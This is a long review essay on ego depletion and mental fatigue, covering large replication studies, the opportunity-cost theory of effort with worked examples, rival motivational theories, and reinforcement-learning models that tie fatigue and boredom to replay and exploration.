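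Miyake and Carruth reviewed 13 studies that measured people's beliefs to test whether depletion is greater among those who think willpower is limited. Eight found no link between belief and depletion. Of the five that did, two found greater depletion among people who believed willpower was unlimited, and only one, with 126 participants, clearly supported the original claim. In the 12-laboratory study, belief made a difference to reaction times but not to errors, and that difference disappeared once Dang's group excluded participants who were guessing. Vohs's group found that belief made no difference.

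The 2010 finding rested on 60 people who each did 24 critical Stroop trials. Miyake and Carruth infer from the published figures that the analysis probably treated these as 1,440 independent observations. Someone who is slow or careless on one trial tends to be so on the others, so counting each trial separately makes the result look far more certain than it is. When Miyake and Carruth repeated the experiment with 187 people, they could not reproduce the pattern.

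Miyake and Carruth also noticed that every study with a positive result had asked about willpower at the start of the session, and that all five studies that asked at the end found nothing. Asking people whether willpower runs out may put the idea into their heads. The review leaves out experiments that deliberately changed people's beliefs, so it doesn't refute the finding that people who have just heard that willpower is unlimited show fewer signs of exhaustion. But Miyake and Carruth cite two experiments in which that message sometimes made self-control worse. The belief studies once looked like a serious problem for the strength model, but they are now too weak to count for much against it or to explain why the large replications found so little.

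### Longer and harder tasks

If short tasks are too mild, researchers can use longer ones. The 2010 meta-analysis had already found larger effects after longer tasks. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019), in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, had people do a Stroop task for an hour and tested their impulse control separately before and after. Dang and colleagues cite this among experiments in which an hour or more of work had medium to large effects, and they suggest that researchers vary the dose systematically. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review by defenders of the theory, recommends longer and stronger tasks and describes the replicability of ego depletion as well established. That description was premature, since the three large studies then available had found effects of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.06.

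Much better evidence came the following year from *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which tested 2,078 people in 14 samples around the world, some in laboratories and some online. It used a demanding antisaccade task that lasted 30 to 40 minutes rather than five or ten. Participants then did a go/no-go task, in which people respond quickly to most signals but must hold back when a particular one appears. The effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, depending on the analysis, and varied hardly more between samples than chance would produce. At that size, a person from the depletion group would do worse than someone from the comparison group about 59 times in 100. The effect was about half the 2010 estimate but five times what Vohs's group had found.

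Baumeister thinks this settles the case. He counts two complete successes and two partial ones among the multi-laboratory studies, and calls ego depletion perhaps the best-replicated finding in social psychology. His count includes the 12-laboratory study, which found a significant but very small effect of 0.10, and a partial success that depends on Dang's reanalysis of the 2016 data. He also blames computers for many failed replications, and notes that the successes mostly involved live contact with an experimenter. The two most recent studies suggest otherwise. Vohs's laboratories used paper, pens and a live experimenter and found almost nothing, while the 2025 study ran partly online and found the largest effect of the four. Time spent on the task is a more likely explanation for the differing results.

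Inzlicht, a psychologist and prominent critic of the strength model whose own laboratory had failed to find ego depletion, also accepts the 2025 result. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he finds the new evidence about as convincing as psychology gets, but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which usually takes hours to appear. He thinks the early theorists were wrong to treat ego depletion as something separate that a few minutes of resisting a biscuit could cause. He argues that the new result does not support the more than 1,000 studies on topics from prejudice to impulse buying, most of which relied on short tasks. Each of their claims needs a new test, and a good one would need about 320 people.

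Inzlicht and Baumeister now agree that long effort impairs later self-control, and both cite health workers who wash their hands less often as a shift goes on. They still disagree about whether the short experiments ever provided evidence of depletion, and the replications support Inzlicht's view that they did not.

### What a small effect means for the theories

On their main measures, the three studies of short tasks put the upper limit of the effect at 0.14, 0.15 and 0.19, all far below the 2010 estimate of 0.62. Other short tasks might produce a larger effect, but nobody has yet found a pair that does so reliably across many laboratories.

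This removes most of the evidence from which Baumeister and his colleagues inferred a depletable stock, but it doesn't rule out every version of one. In the earlier calculation, a few minutes of resisting chocolate cut persistence by only a tenth. The people who followed Vohs's harder letter rule for eight minutes gave up about 3% sooner. A large stock that drains slowly would explain both this small effect and the clearer effect of half an hour of hard work. But other theories would explain them too, and the dramatic early results that seemed to require a stock have not replicated. None of the large studies repeated the experiments on conservation, where people held back for a task still to come, or did badly on one they hadn't expected. Those experiments are now the best reason to believe in a stock, but they rely on the kind of short tasks that had little effect in the replications.

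The 2025 result tests only a small part of the strength model. In both the antisaccade task and the go/no-go task, people have to hold back a quick response to something on a screen, so the result doesn't test the claim that all self-control draws on a single resource. A drop in performance also doesn't show whether tired people couldn't do better or no longer wanted to. Offering some of them a large reward after the 40 minutes could help to show which, but it couldn't show whether people who then did better had been conserving the resource or had lost interest.

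The failed replications do not favor the opportunity-cost account. A few minutes of crossing out letters hardly changes what else a student could be doing that afternoon, so that account also gives little reason to expect a large effect. Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel had proposed in 2012 that depletion is a loss of motivation, which implies that people should care less about the second task after exerting self-control. Vohs's group found instead that the depletion group reported being just as motivated as the comparison group, which is the closest these studies came to testing a rival theory. But if short tasks barely affect later performance, there may have been no loss of motivation to detect. A fair test of either the resource or the opportunity-cost account needs people who are actually tired and a prediction on which the two accounts disagree.

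## The claim that fatigue signals a better use of the mind

In December 2013 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the fullest statement of the opportunity-cost account, the paper by Kurzban and colleagues, together with about thirty commentaries from other researchers. Their theory needs no fuel and no reserve. It starts from a capacity and proceeds in five steps:

1. The mental processes behind executive control can serve only a few tasks at once.
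2. Using them for one task therefore means giving up the next-best use of them.
3. The mind estimates how much that next-best use is worth.
4. People feel this estimate as mental effort.
5. The feeling makes people put less executive control into the present task, so they perform worse, other things being equal.

On this account, a person does worse late in the afternoon because she is using these mental processes less, or using them partly for something else, and not because a resource has run out. The feeling of effort resembles hunger, which gets people to eat before they have worked out that they need to. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of cognitive science, made a related proposal in 1967: emotions exist to pull the mind away from its current goal when something more pressing comes up, because it can pursue so few goals at a time.

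A theory that starts from a capacity can also explain more easily why seeing doesn't tire people. The parts of the brain that process sight can't do arithmetic or plan a holiday, so looking out of a train window takes nothing away from either. But executive control can serve almost any task, so a person could nearly always be using it for something else.

### One task at two prices

Suppose a proofreader's work is worth 5 units a minute to her, counting her pay, her satisfaction and anything else she gets from it. The best other use of her mind is idle thought about the weekend, worth 2 units a minute. The opportunity cost of proofreading is therefore 2 units a minute, and she comes out 3 ahead. Then a friend sends a message about a flat she wants to rent, and answering it would be worth 6 units a minute. The proofreading is no harder than before, but its opportunity cost has risen to 6 units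 a minute, so carrying on leaves her 1 worse off.

| Situation | Value of proofreading | Value of best alternative | Gain from carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only idle thoughts to turn to | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A message is waiting | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| A message is waiting and her pay goes up | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If the feeling of effort is proportional to the opportunity cost, the same page should feel three times as effortful once the message arrives. A resource theorist would expect no change, because receiving a message doesn't use up the resource. The opportunity cost depends only on the best alternative. If she could also listen to the radio, worth 3 units, the opportunity cost of proofreading would still be 6, not 9, because she could choose only one of the two alternatives.

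The theory is ambiguous about the pay rise in the last row. She should now carry on, but it is less clear whether the work should feel any easier. Kurzban and colleagues describe effort as the feeling produced by weighing costs against benefits, which suggests that it should ease when the pay goes up. They also describe it as a measurement of the costs, "especially the opportunity cost", in which case the work should feel as hard as before, because she is still ignoring the message. The reward experiments fit the second description better, since rewarded people keep up their performance but still grow more tired. However, those experiments tracked tiredness over hours, not the effort of a particular minute.

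*Monotonous tasks require self-control because they interfere with endogenous reward* (Ainslie, 2013), one of the commentaries, links self-control to how close the competing motives are in strength. The proofreader needs little self-control when the alternative is worth 2 and a good deal when it is worth 4.5. By the same reasoning, she needs little when it is worth 20, because she will put the text down. If effort measures opportunity cost, however, it should keep rising with the value of the alternative for as long as she keeps working.

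People seldom stop work outright when something better comes along. More often they keep working with only part of their attention. The theory allows for this because a person can divide her control between tasks. Suppose the proofreader can split her attention into quarters. The first quarter she gives the text is worth 2 units a minute, because it catches the glaring errors. The second is worth 1.5, the third 1 and the fourth 0.5, for a total of 5. If a quarter of her attention spent daydreaming is worth 0.4 units a minute, she should give the text all four quarters. If it is worth 0.75, she should spend one quarter daydreaming, which gives her 4.5 units from the text and 0.75 from the daydream. If it is worth 1.25, she should spend two quarters daydreaming. The text then yields 3.5 units, 30% less than with her full attention, although she is able to proofread as well as ever.

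### How the mind could know what it is missing

The proofreader knows what a message is worth because it is on her screen. Some commentators doubted that the mind could make such estimates in general. A person could do a practically unlimited number of things at any moment. Kurzban and colleagues consider two or three in each of their examples, without explaining how the mind would select them or compare activities as different as long division and daydreaming.

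Opportunity-cost theory requires the mind to compare unlike things and to value things that nobody has offered. The first requirement is the less serious difficulty, since people compare a film with an hour's sleep every evening. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* (Massar, Csathó and Van der Linden, 2018) lists several brain areas that studies of economic choice have linked to subjective value, including the ventral striatum and the anterior cingulate cortex. This suggests that the brain can value very different options, but those studies mostly concern options that an experimenter has presented. When nobody has offered any options, the mind might consider only what the surroundings bring to mind, such as a phone on the desk or a smell of cooking. It might also use a running average of the value it usually gets from its time instead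 of considering particular options, an idea that later theorists worked out in detail.

Commentators also complained that the theory does not specify whether the estimate is automatic or deliberate. It can hardly be wholly deliberate, because a proofreader who had already worked out that she should answer the message would not need a feeling to prompt her. But deliberate thought must have some influence. Remembering that the text is due at five raises the value of finishing it, and perhaps lowers the value of the weekend plans that would have to wait. The theory also does not specify how much people's estimates differ, so it does not explain why one student finds an essay much harder than another student with the same evening ahead.

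Several theories claim that the feeling of fatigue reduces effort. Massar and colleagues point out that, if so, people who feel more tired should be more inclined to avoid effort. They mention one study that looked for this and found no significant correlation. A single null result is weak evidence, especially since one person's 7 on a rating scale may be another's 5. But in 2018, a link that most of these theories depend on still lacked direct support.

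### Daydreaming as the alternative that is always there

Participants in a laboratory often have little else to do, since they have put their phones away and agreed to stay for an hour. If they had no alternative at all, the opportunity cost would be zero, and the theory would imply that they find the task effortless and could continue indefinitely. Neither is believable, so one commentator suggested that the theory might have to be combined with the idea of a limited resource.

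Kurzban and colleagues answer that people can always daydream. *Feeling the force*, a 2018 study of a simulated workday, explains that daydreaming is immediately rewarding and that people can do it whenever they like by taking some of their mental resources away from the task. The opportunity cost of a laboratory task therefore never falls to zero.

Daydreaming can also explain why hard tasks feel more effortful than easy ones when the pay and surroundings are the same. Suppose an undisturbed daydream is worth 2 units a minute. Someone doing one-back may be able to keep three-quarters of the daydream going, and so gives up 0.5 units a minute. Three-back leaves no room for the daydream, so she gives up all 2. Three-back would therefore feel more effortful because it displaces more of the daydream.

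Critics object that daydreaming may not need executive control. The theory concerns the opportunity cost of using control for one thing instead of another. If daydreaming uses none, it doesn't compete with a task for control, even when the task takes up all of a person's control.

Some daydreams evidently need executive control. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with a landlord, for example, means holding a goal in mind and steering back to it. But many others arise unintentionally, and executive control keeps them out. A defender of the opportunity-cost theory could say that a task still excludes these daydreams, even though it shares no mechanism with them, because a person can attend properly to only one train of thought.

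This keeps daydreaming as an alternative, but it changes the theory. Anything that occupies attention now has an opportunity cost, and an absorbing film occupies attention as thoroughly as mental arithmetic does. Yet people don't usually find an absorbing film effortful. To explain this, a defender would have to say that the film is worth more than the daydream it displaces, and that people feel effort only when the balance is poor. This treats effort as a balance, which fits the reward experiments less well than treating it as a measure of costs.

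Ainslie connects boredom with daydreaming in a different way. He thinks that boring tasks are unpleasant because they interfere with what he calls endogenous reward, roughly the reward that people supply for themselves, as in imagination. He describes this concept as new and potentially controversial. Watching a screen for rare signals demands very little thought, but it keeps interrupting anything more entertaining that the watcher might think about. An advantage of this explanation is that it doesn't require daydreams to use executive control, since the task only has to interrupt them. Ainslie agrees with Kurzban and colleagues that self-control doesn't draw on a depletable resource.

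Another problem is how to value a daydream. Most people in a waiting room reach for a phone or an old magazine, which suggests that they don't value their own thoughts very highly. If the only evidence that people's daydreams are valuable is that they find their work effortful, that value doesn't explain the effort. The strength model has the same problem with its limited resource. An experimenter could measure the value of daydreams separately, for example by finding out how much money people would take to do something dull instead of sitting with their thoughts. The experimenter could then check whether those who ask for more also find the same memory task more effortful.

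### Whether control is costly in itself

In one of the commentaries, Wouter Kool and Matthew Botvinick welcomed the move from resources to motivation but thought the opportunity cost was an unnecessary complication. They favoured a simpler view, in which executive control has an intrinsic cost. On this view, people dislike exerting control whatever else they could be doing, much as they dislike carrying a heavy bag.

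Researchers can measure this dislike in money. Massar and colleagues describe the usual method, in which people choose between a demanding task for a larger reward and an undemanding one for a smaller reward. The experimenter varies the sums until they find the two offers equally attractive. Someone who is indifferent between £2 for three-back and £1.40 for one-back needs an extra 60p to do the harder task. But the method doesn't show whether the 60p compensates her for exerting more control, as Kool and Botvinick would expect, or for giving up the daydreams that one-back would have allowed.

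Choices between tasks don't separate the two views much better. Suppose that proofreading is worth 5 units a minute, the control it requires has an intrinsic cost of 1, and the alternatives require no control. Proofreading then has a net value of 4, so the proofreader should continue when the alternative is worth 2 and stop when it is worth 6. She should do the same if control has no intrinsic cost. Her choice differs only when the alternative is worth between 4 and 5, and experimenters can't measure the value of something like daydreaming that precisely.

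The views do differ on how the work should feel. If the cost is intrinsic, the proofreader should find the page equally effortful before and after the message arrives. If effort measures opportunity cost, the page should feel harder once there is something better to do. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to change the alternative, keep the task the same and ask people how effortful the task feels.

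Kurzban's group replied that positing an intrinsic cost doesn't explain why control should cost anything, which is the question that most needs an answer. The objection is reasonable, because executive control is useful, and people who disliked using it for no reason would seem to be at a disadvantage to people who didn't. A feeling that discourages useful thought makes more sense if it tracks something the thinker is losing.

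An intrinsic cost can have an explanation, though. Pain is unpleasant in itself, and we can explain why, since animals that avoided painful things tended to survive. A fixed dislike of control could likewise have evolved as a rule of thumb if using control on one thing usually meant missing something else. Kool and Botvinick would then be right about how the feeling works, and Kurzban and colleagues about why people have it. The reply gives a good reason to look for a deeper explanation, but it isn't evidence that effort rises and falls with the alternatives a person has at the moment.

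### Other theories that weigh effort against reward

Kurzban and colleagues were not the first to explain fatigue by how people weigh gains against losses. According to Massar and colleagues, Thorndike thought that tired people might do worse because they had less desire to make an effort. Later, Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman gave the idea a general form, in which people gain more from better results, lose more by trying harder, and look for the level of effort that gives them the most overall. In Kanfer's version, fatigue increases what they lose by trying harder.

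Suppose that careful proofreading produces a result worth 5 units and takes effort that costs 2, while skimming produces a result worth 3.5 and takes effort that costs 1. Careful proofreading has a net value of 3 and skimming 2.5, so the proofreader is careful. If fatigue doubles the cost of effort, the net values become 1 and 1.5, so she skims. This calculation works whatever the cost of effort consists of, which is mainly where the theories differ.

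In Robert Hockey's motivational control theory, the drawback of effort is strain. When noise or tiredness, for example, makes conditions harder, a person can keep up her performance by trying harder, which Hockey calls compensatory effort, and putting up with the discomfort. Otherwise she can lower her standards or drop the goal. A higher level of control monitors her effort and performance and chooses between these responses. This makes sense of the students who felt more tired on the longer SAT but scored better, since they had an important goal and put up with discomfort to reach it.

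In an old series of experiments by Dennis Holding and others, people had to find a fault in an electrical circuit. They could test several circuits, which took more effort but made success more likely, or test only one and risk missing the fault. Tired people chose the easy, risky option more often than rested people, which can be a way of lowering one's standards. Massar and colleagues value these experiments as the first to treat weighing effort against success as an explicit choice. The result fits Hockey's theory well, but it also fits any other theory in which tired people are less willing to make an effort.

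André and colleagues group Hockey with the theorists who trace the limits on performance to the structure of the mind, such as a bottleneck. Kurzban and colleagues start from much the same limit, but in their theory the discomfort comes from what the person is missing and makes her reduce her effort, whereas in Hockey's it comes from her decision to keep her effort up. If Kurzban and colleagues are right, the proofreader's work should feel harder as soon as the message arrives. Hockey's theory gives no reason to expect more strain unless she has to try harder to keep her mind on the page, though she may well decide to leave the page for later.

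Maarten Boksem and Mattie Tops proposed in 2008 that the brain weighs the energy an activity uses against its rewards, such as food or money. They suggested that the anterior insula might monitor effort, the nucleus accumbens respond to reward and the anterior cingulate cortex track the outcomes of actions. In their account, as in the later version of the strength model, people may save energy while they still have plenty.

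In Boksem and Tops's theory, effort has an energetic cost even for someone who has nothing else to do. A prisoner set to do sums in an empty cell would tire of them because they use energy and bring him no reward. Kurzban and colleagues would have to explain his fatigue by what the sums keep his mind from doing, such as daydreaming. But thinking uses little extra energy, and it is hard to see why anyone would need a strong feeling to conserve it. Boksem and Tops's theory would be more plausible if the cost were a local shortage or some other bodily effect of sustained work that is out of proportion to the calories used.

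*When do we experience effort?* points out that a theory that treats effort as a signal of costs can include fuel use and damage to the body as well as lost opportunities. Such a theory can explain the effort of climbing a steep hill and of filling in a tax form in the same way. Kurzban and colleagues leave room for this when they write that effort measures "especially" the opportunity cost. But this makes their theory harder to refute, because they could attribute any effort that remains when there are no alternatives to another cost.

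The account most similar to theirs is *Why self-control seems (but may not be) limited*, which Michael Inzlicht, Brandon Schmeichel and Neil Macrae published in 2014. They argue that people try to balance "have-to" goals, which they pursue out of duty, with "want-to" goals, which they enjoy. After people work on have-to goals for a while, their priorities shift towards want-to goals. Their self-control then seems to have run out, although they could still exert it. If so, tired people should not do worse at everything. A proofreader who can't face another page might happily concentrate on a chess problem for two hours if she plays chess for pleasure.

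Inzlicht and colleagues differ from Kurzban and colleagues in making the value of the alternative depend on what a person has already done. In the five steps that Kurzban and colleagues set out in 2013, the opportunity cost of proofreading is the value of the best alternative at that moment. If two women have the same message waiting, that cost is the same for the one who has just sat down and the one who has been at her desk since breakfast. According to Inzlicht and colleagues, the woman who has worked all morning should find the message harder to resist. They suggest that evolution favoured animals that divided their time between exploiting known rewards and exploring for new ones, so that a long spell of one makes the other more attractive.

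## Why a signal of lost opportunities should grow with time

A proofreader usually finds a page much more effortful at noon than at nine. Kurzban and colleagues' reasoning implies that the noon page should feel no more effortful if her only alternative all morning is idle thought. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, say the main puzzle for theories that explain fatigue by opportunity costs or by shifts in motivation is why the cost of using executive control should rise, or the benefit fall, over hours of work.

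### The price of a second

A theory needs a way to price a person's time before it can explain why the price should rise. Instead of comparing every alternative, Boureau and colleagues suggest, the mind can keep a running average of what it earns, the average reward rate. In *Performance-gated deliberation*, this is the total reward over a long run of trials divided by the total time:

r = total reward ÷ total time.

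If a person usually earns r units of reward per second, spending t seconds on a response means giving up r × t units.

Suppose a quiz gives 4 points for each right answer. Quick answers are right 60% of the time, and taking two more seconds raises that to 80%, which adds 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points on average. Someone who usually earns 0.25 points a second gives up 0.5 points in those two seconds, so she should take them. Someone who earns 0.5 points a second gives up 1 point, so she should answer quickly. The break-even rate is 0.4 points a second.

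Foraging animals face the same choice. A bird should leave a fruit tree once it picks fruit more slowly there than it does on average elsewhere. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) extended similar reasoning to thought. In its model, an animal deliberates when making a better choice is worth the time deliberation takes, and otherwise acts from habit.

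### Why a constant price does not tire anyone

The quiz player who earns 0.5 points a second should skip the extra care on both her first question and her thousandth, and the player who earns 0.25 should take it on both. A constant opportunity cost makes people save time from the start, but it doesn't make them tired. A break would serve no purpose, because they would come back to the same opportunity cost and make the same choices.

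The price could change during a session, since r is a running average. But consider someone used to earning 0.3 points a second who sits down to a dull task that pays 0.2. Her average drifts down towards 0.2, her time gets cheaper, and she should become more careful as the session goes on. Only a task that pays better than usual would push the price up. An unpaid break would then bring it down again, which looks a little like recovery from fatigue, but the theory would have to predict that the best-paid work is the most tiring. (Otto and Daw have tested the more modest prediction that people take less care when the reward rate is high.)

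Because r also includes earnings from the current task, *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* splits the cost of time into what a person could earn outside the task and an "apportionment cost", which depends on how much of their time the task takes up. This split makes the estimate of the cost more accurate, but it doesn't explain why the cost would rise between nine and noon.

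The other possibility is that the benefit of effort falls. Boureau and colleagues suggest that the mind judges this benefit by controllability, the gap between the best outcome a person could get and a typical one. Someone who learns that being careful makes no difference should therefore stop being careful. This explains well why people give up on unsolvable puzzles, including the tracing figures in the radish experiment, but not why they tire of tasks where care keeps improving the outcome. Practice can also lower the benefit of deliberating, because habits become accurate. But habits also make a task easier, whereas fatigue makes it harder.

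### An alternative that work makes more valuable

Agrawal and colleagues argue that a complete opportunity-cost theory must specify the alternative a person gives up by continuing a task and explain why the opportunity cost changes over time as it does. The 2013 theory's appeal to daydreaming partly meets the first requirement but does little to meet the second.

Agrawal and colleagues base their own answer on the choice between earning rewards now and learning something that will help a person earn more later. A person can learn by exploring, which means trying things whose value she doesn't know, or by offline computation, which means processing past experience while not acting. Someone who knows all the rules of chess, for example, still has to think to find the best move. Agrawal and colleagues propose that boredom signals the value of exploring and fatigue signals the value of offline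 computation.

The model of fatigue comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program or an animal can learn from rewards which actions to take. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and corrects it after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the best next action − old estimate).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The discount γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

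A rat in a corridor passes places A, B and C and then finds food worth 1 point. Let α be 1, γ be 0.9 and every estimate start at 0. On the first run only the estimate for C changes, to 1, because the rat had not yet learned that C was worth anything when it passed B. On the second run the estimate for B rises to 0.9, and on the third the estimate for A rises to 0.81. The rat needs three runs to learn these values, although it knew the corridor's layout and reward after the first run.

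The learner could have stopped after the first run and applied the formula to its memory of B and then to its memory of A. This would have given it the same estimates without another run. Richard Sutton proposed a scheme of this kind, called Dyna, in 1991. In Dyna, the learner applies one formula both to real steps and to steps it simulates from what it knows of the world.

Something similar seems to happen in the brain. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat stands still, rests or sleeps, those cells sometimes fire in sequences that trace a path through other places, which neuroscientists call replay. Replay rarely occurs while the rat is running. Agrawal and colleagues think this is because the hippocampus can represent only one location at a time. If so, this limit gives replay an opportunity cost, because an animal has to stop working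 to think the work over.

### When a replay is worth its time

In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw worked out how much a single replay is worth. It depends on the gain, which is how much better the animal's choices at the replayed place would become, and the need, which is how often it expects to be there. A great improvement at a spot the rat will never revisit is worth nothing. Agrawal and colleagues subtract the cost of the delay:

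net value of a replay = γ^τ × (gain × need) − (1 − γ^τ) × V.

V is the reward the animal expects from acting immediately, and τ is the time a replay takes compared with a real step. Rats replay paths at about 1,000 centimetres a second and run at about 40, so τ is about 0.04. With γ at 0.9, the delay from one replay therefore reduces V by about 0.4%.

Early in learning, V might be 0.2 and a replay might add 0.05 to future reward. The delay from replaying reduces future reward by less than 0.001, so the animal should stop and replay. Once it knows its way around, V might be 0.8 and another replay might add only 0.001. The delay now reduces future reward by more than 0.003, so the animal should keep moving. Agrawal and colleagues propose that when replay has a positive net value, people feel it as fatigue.

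On this account, fatigue behaves like a backlog of experience that the mind has not yet thought through. Work adds to the backlog and raises the value of stopping, while rest clears it and lowers that value. This meets the second demand without anything running out. The theory therefore closely resembles a depletion theory, since in both, work moves a quantity one way and rest moves it back.

### Simulated mazes

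Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent in a nine-by-six grid with a few walls and one reward. At every step the agent found the best available replay and carried it out if its net value was positive. Otherwise it moved. On the first trip it replayed nothing, because it had not yet found the reward. It then replayed a lot, but stopped after more trips because its estimates were good enough. In an easier four-by-six grid it replayed much less.

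They identify the middle phase with fatigue, and use the comparison between the grids to explain why three-back tires people more than one-back. One-back soon becomes automatic, while three-back leaves a lot to learn. The model also offers a reason for the trade-off between work and rest that Kool and Botvinick measured but did not explain. In the model, people give up earnings to rest because rest gives them time for replay.

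The simulations don't quite show fatigue growing, though. The agent replays as soon as a replay is worthwhile, so it never builds up a large backlog. Experiments on people usually make them carry on, but Agrawal and colleagues did not simulate an agent that has to keep working. In the corridor example, the value of stopping jumps after the first run and then falls, because further runs teach the rat what replay would have taught it. The same would probably happen to an agent that had to keep working. A steady climb in fatigue over three hours needs a task that keeps producing new things to work out.

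Agrawal and colleagues admit that the way their agent chooses the best replay is also unrealistic. The agent calculates the value of every possible replay, which takes more computation than the replay it chooses. A brain would need a rule of thumb that takes less computation.

### Boredom and the value of looking elsewhere

The account of boredom meets the second requirement more convincingly. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a choice between two options. One always gives 1 point. The other starts at 0, and its value rises or falls by 1 each round with equal probability, whether or not anyone checks it.

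The expected value of the unchosen option stays at 0, but the chance that its actual value has reached 2 or more is 31% after four rounds and 40% after 16, when larger values are also possible. Looking at it loses 1 point on average, but the person can then switch if it is better and go back if it isn't. Being able to switch is worth an average of 0.44 points in each later round if she looks after four rounds, and 1.17 if she looks after 16. Looking is therefore worthwhile after four rounds only if at least three more rounds remain, while after 16 rounds one more is enough.

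So an alternative can become more tempting even though its average value hasn't changed, because a person who stays on one task knows less and less about it. This can apply even to the proofreader, whose unchanging morning seemed to rule out an explanation of this kind, because she knows exactly what the page in front of her is worth but hasn't checked on anything else since nine.

Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments by Andra Geana and others that fit the account. People predicted the next number in a series. In one version the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn, and in another the computer told them each number in advance. When they could switch freely between versions, people spent the most time on the first, although the second paid better.

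### What happens after a two-minute rest

The main evidence on fatigue that Agrawal and colleagues want to explain comes from Helton and Russell (2015), *Rest is best*. Students watched small black ovals that flashed on a screen every 1.2 seconds. They had to press the space bar if an oval was 25 millimetres from the centre and do nothing if it was 20 millimetres away. The task is hard enough for performance to slip within a few minutes.

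In the first experiment, 266 students did the task for a little under two minutes. For the next 1.76 minutes, one group rested while the screen showed how much time remained, another watched for the letter O among Ds and backward Ds, and the third continued with the ovals. When all three groups were tested on the ovals again, the rested group was better at telling near from far than before the interruption, and the other two were worse. Every group responded more slowly than before, by 18 milliseconds after rest, 33 after the letters and 70 after more ovals.

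The second experiment had 521 students, a longer first stretch and two more groups, who did short memory tasks during the interruption, one with letters and the other with the positions of dots. The table shows the change from just before the interruption to just after it. Sensitivity runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

| Interruption | Change in sensitivity | Change in reaction time (ms) |
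|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | −12 |
| Memory for letters | +0.024 | +4 |
| Watching for a letter | +0.004 | +25 |
| Memory for positions | −0.011 | +18 |
| More ovals | −0.043 | +41 |

Helton and Russell had predicted this pattern from a resource theory. They think that particular kinds of processing have their own resources, rather than all drawing on one general reserve of willpower, and they object when critics such as Kurzban treat the two views as the same. On their theory, a break helps to the extent that it spares the resources the task has been using. Remembering letters needs neither spatial memory nor sustained watching, so it should help more than the other two substitute tasks.

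Agrawal and colleagues predict the same order for another reason. If replaying a task uses the same perceptual and decision processes as doing it, an interruption that occupies those processes leaves less opportunity for replay. A student remembering letters can replay the ovals in the background better than one watching a screen for an O. The experiments can't distinguish between the two theories.

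The order is also weaker support for either of them than it looks. Helton and Russell point out that their theory allowed only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five conditions, so a match would occur by chance 1.7% of the time. But nearly every theory of fatigue puts rest first and more of the same task last, which leaves six possible orders for the three tasks in between. Their theory allows two of those six, so the part of the result that concerns shared processing had a one-in-three chance of coming out right by luck.

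Alejandro Lleras, in a release from the Illinois News Bureau, offers an explanation that involves neither replay nor a resource. He thinks the brain responds to change, so people get worse at a goal when they attend to it for too long, and briefly switching the goal off and on again keeps them focused. This explains why a short break works, but it would need some addition to explain why one substitute task should work better than another.

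### Whether rest has to involve replay

People replay experience when they rest, and this seems to be useful. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, signs of replay in brain scans taken during rest correlated with how people later revised their choices after the rewards changed. This is good evidence that rest has computational value, but it doesn't show that people who need more replay feel more tired.

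Memory experiments have the opposite problem. *Awake, Offline Processing during Associative Learning* found that people remembered material better after a period of doing something else, but it could not rule out recovery from fatigue as the explanation. The improvement could come from replay of the material during the break or from the recovery of something that work had run down, and the score on the next test would be the same either way.

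Another difficulty is that the brain may not replay the task a person is resting from. According to *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, rats in the middle of a task often replay parts of the maze they are not using, paths they have learned to avoid, or places they visited on earlier days. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* describes these features as hard to fit into a single framework. A student resting from the oval-detection task might likewise replay last night's party, which would not improve her performance.

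Replay also seems too fast to explain how long recovery takes. If people replay experience 25 times as fast as they live it, they can go over 32 minutes of work once in less than a minute and a half. Yet the volunteers in *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control* still felt some tiredness 20 minutes after finishing 32 minutes of work. Perhaps each step needs many replays, or the mind spends most of a break on other things. But then the length of recovery depends on quantities that nobody has measured, which is also a common complaint about the strength model.

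Agrawal and colleagues concede that nobody has directly tested whether fatigue signals the value of replay. Denying people a break wouldn't separate this idea from a resource theory, which also predicts that they will be tired. A better test would disrupt offline processing while people rest, for example with magnetic brain stimulation, and then measure their performance, tiredness and wish to rest again. If replay makes rest valuable, rest without it should help much less.

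Patients with damage to the hippocampus look like a natural version of this test. Agrawal and colleagues expect that such patients do get tired, and they give two reasons why this wouldn't refute their theory. Other brain areas may also do offline processing, and the frontal areas that judge whether replay is worthwhile may keep signalling fatigue even when the hippocampus can't respond. Both reasons are plausible, but if we accept both, hardly any finding about fatigue in these patients could count against the theory. How much they recover with rest would be more informative, since the second reason implies that they should feel tired but benefit less from a break.

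### Tasks with nothing left to learn

In the model, fatigue disappears once the agent has learned the task, but much tiring work involves little learning. Experienced proofreaders tire even though they already know how to spell, and students in the last hour of the SAT are unlikely to be refining their strategy for the next one. Agrawal and colleagues expect mental simulation to be most useful when actions have consequences several steps later, as in mazes and games. Judging whether an oval is 20 or 25 millimetres from the centre of a screen is very unlike these tasks, yet it tires people within minutes.

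Even three-back fits this account poorly. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the growing impulsiveness of Blain's volunteers to incomplete learning, but the volunteers' performance was steady for all six hours. If they still had so much to learn in the fifth hour, their scores should have improved somewhat.

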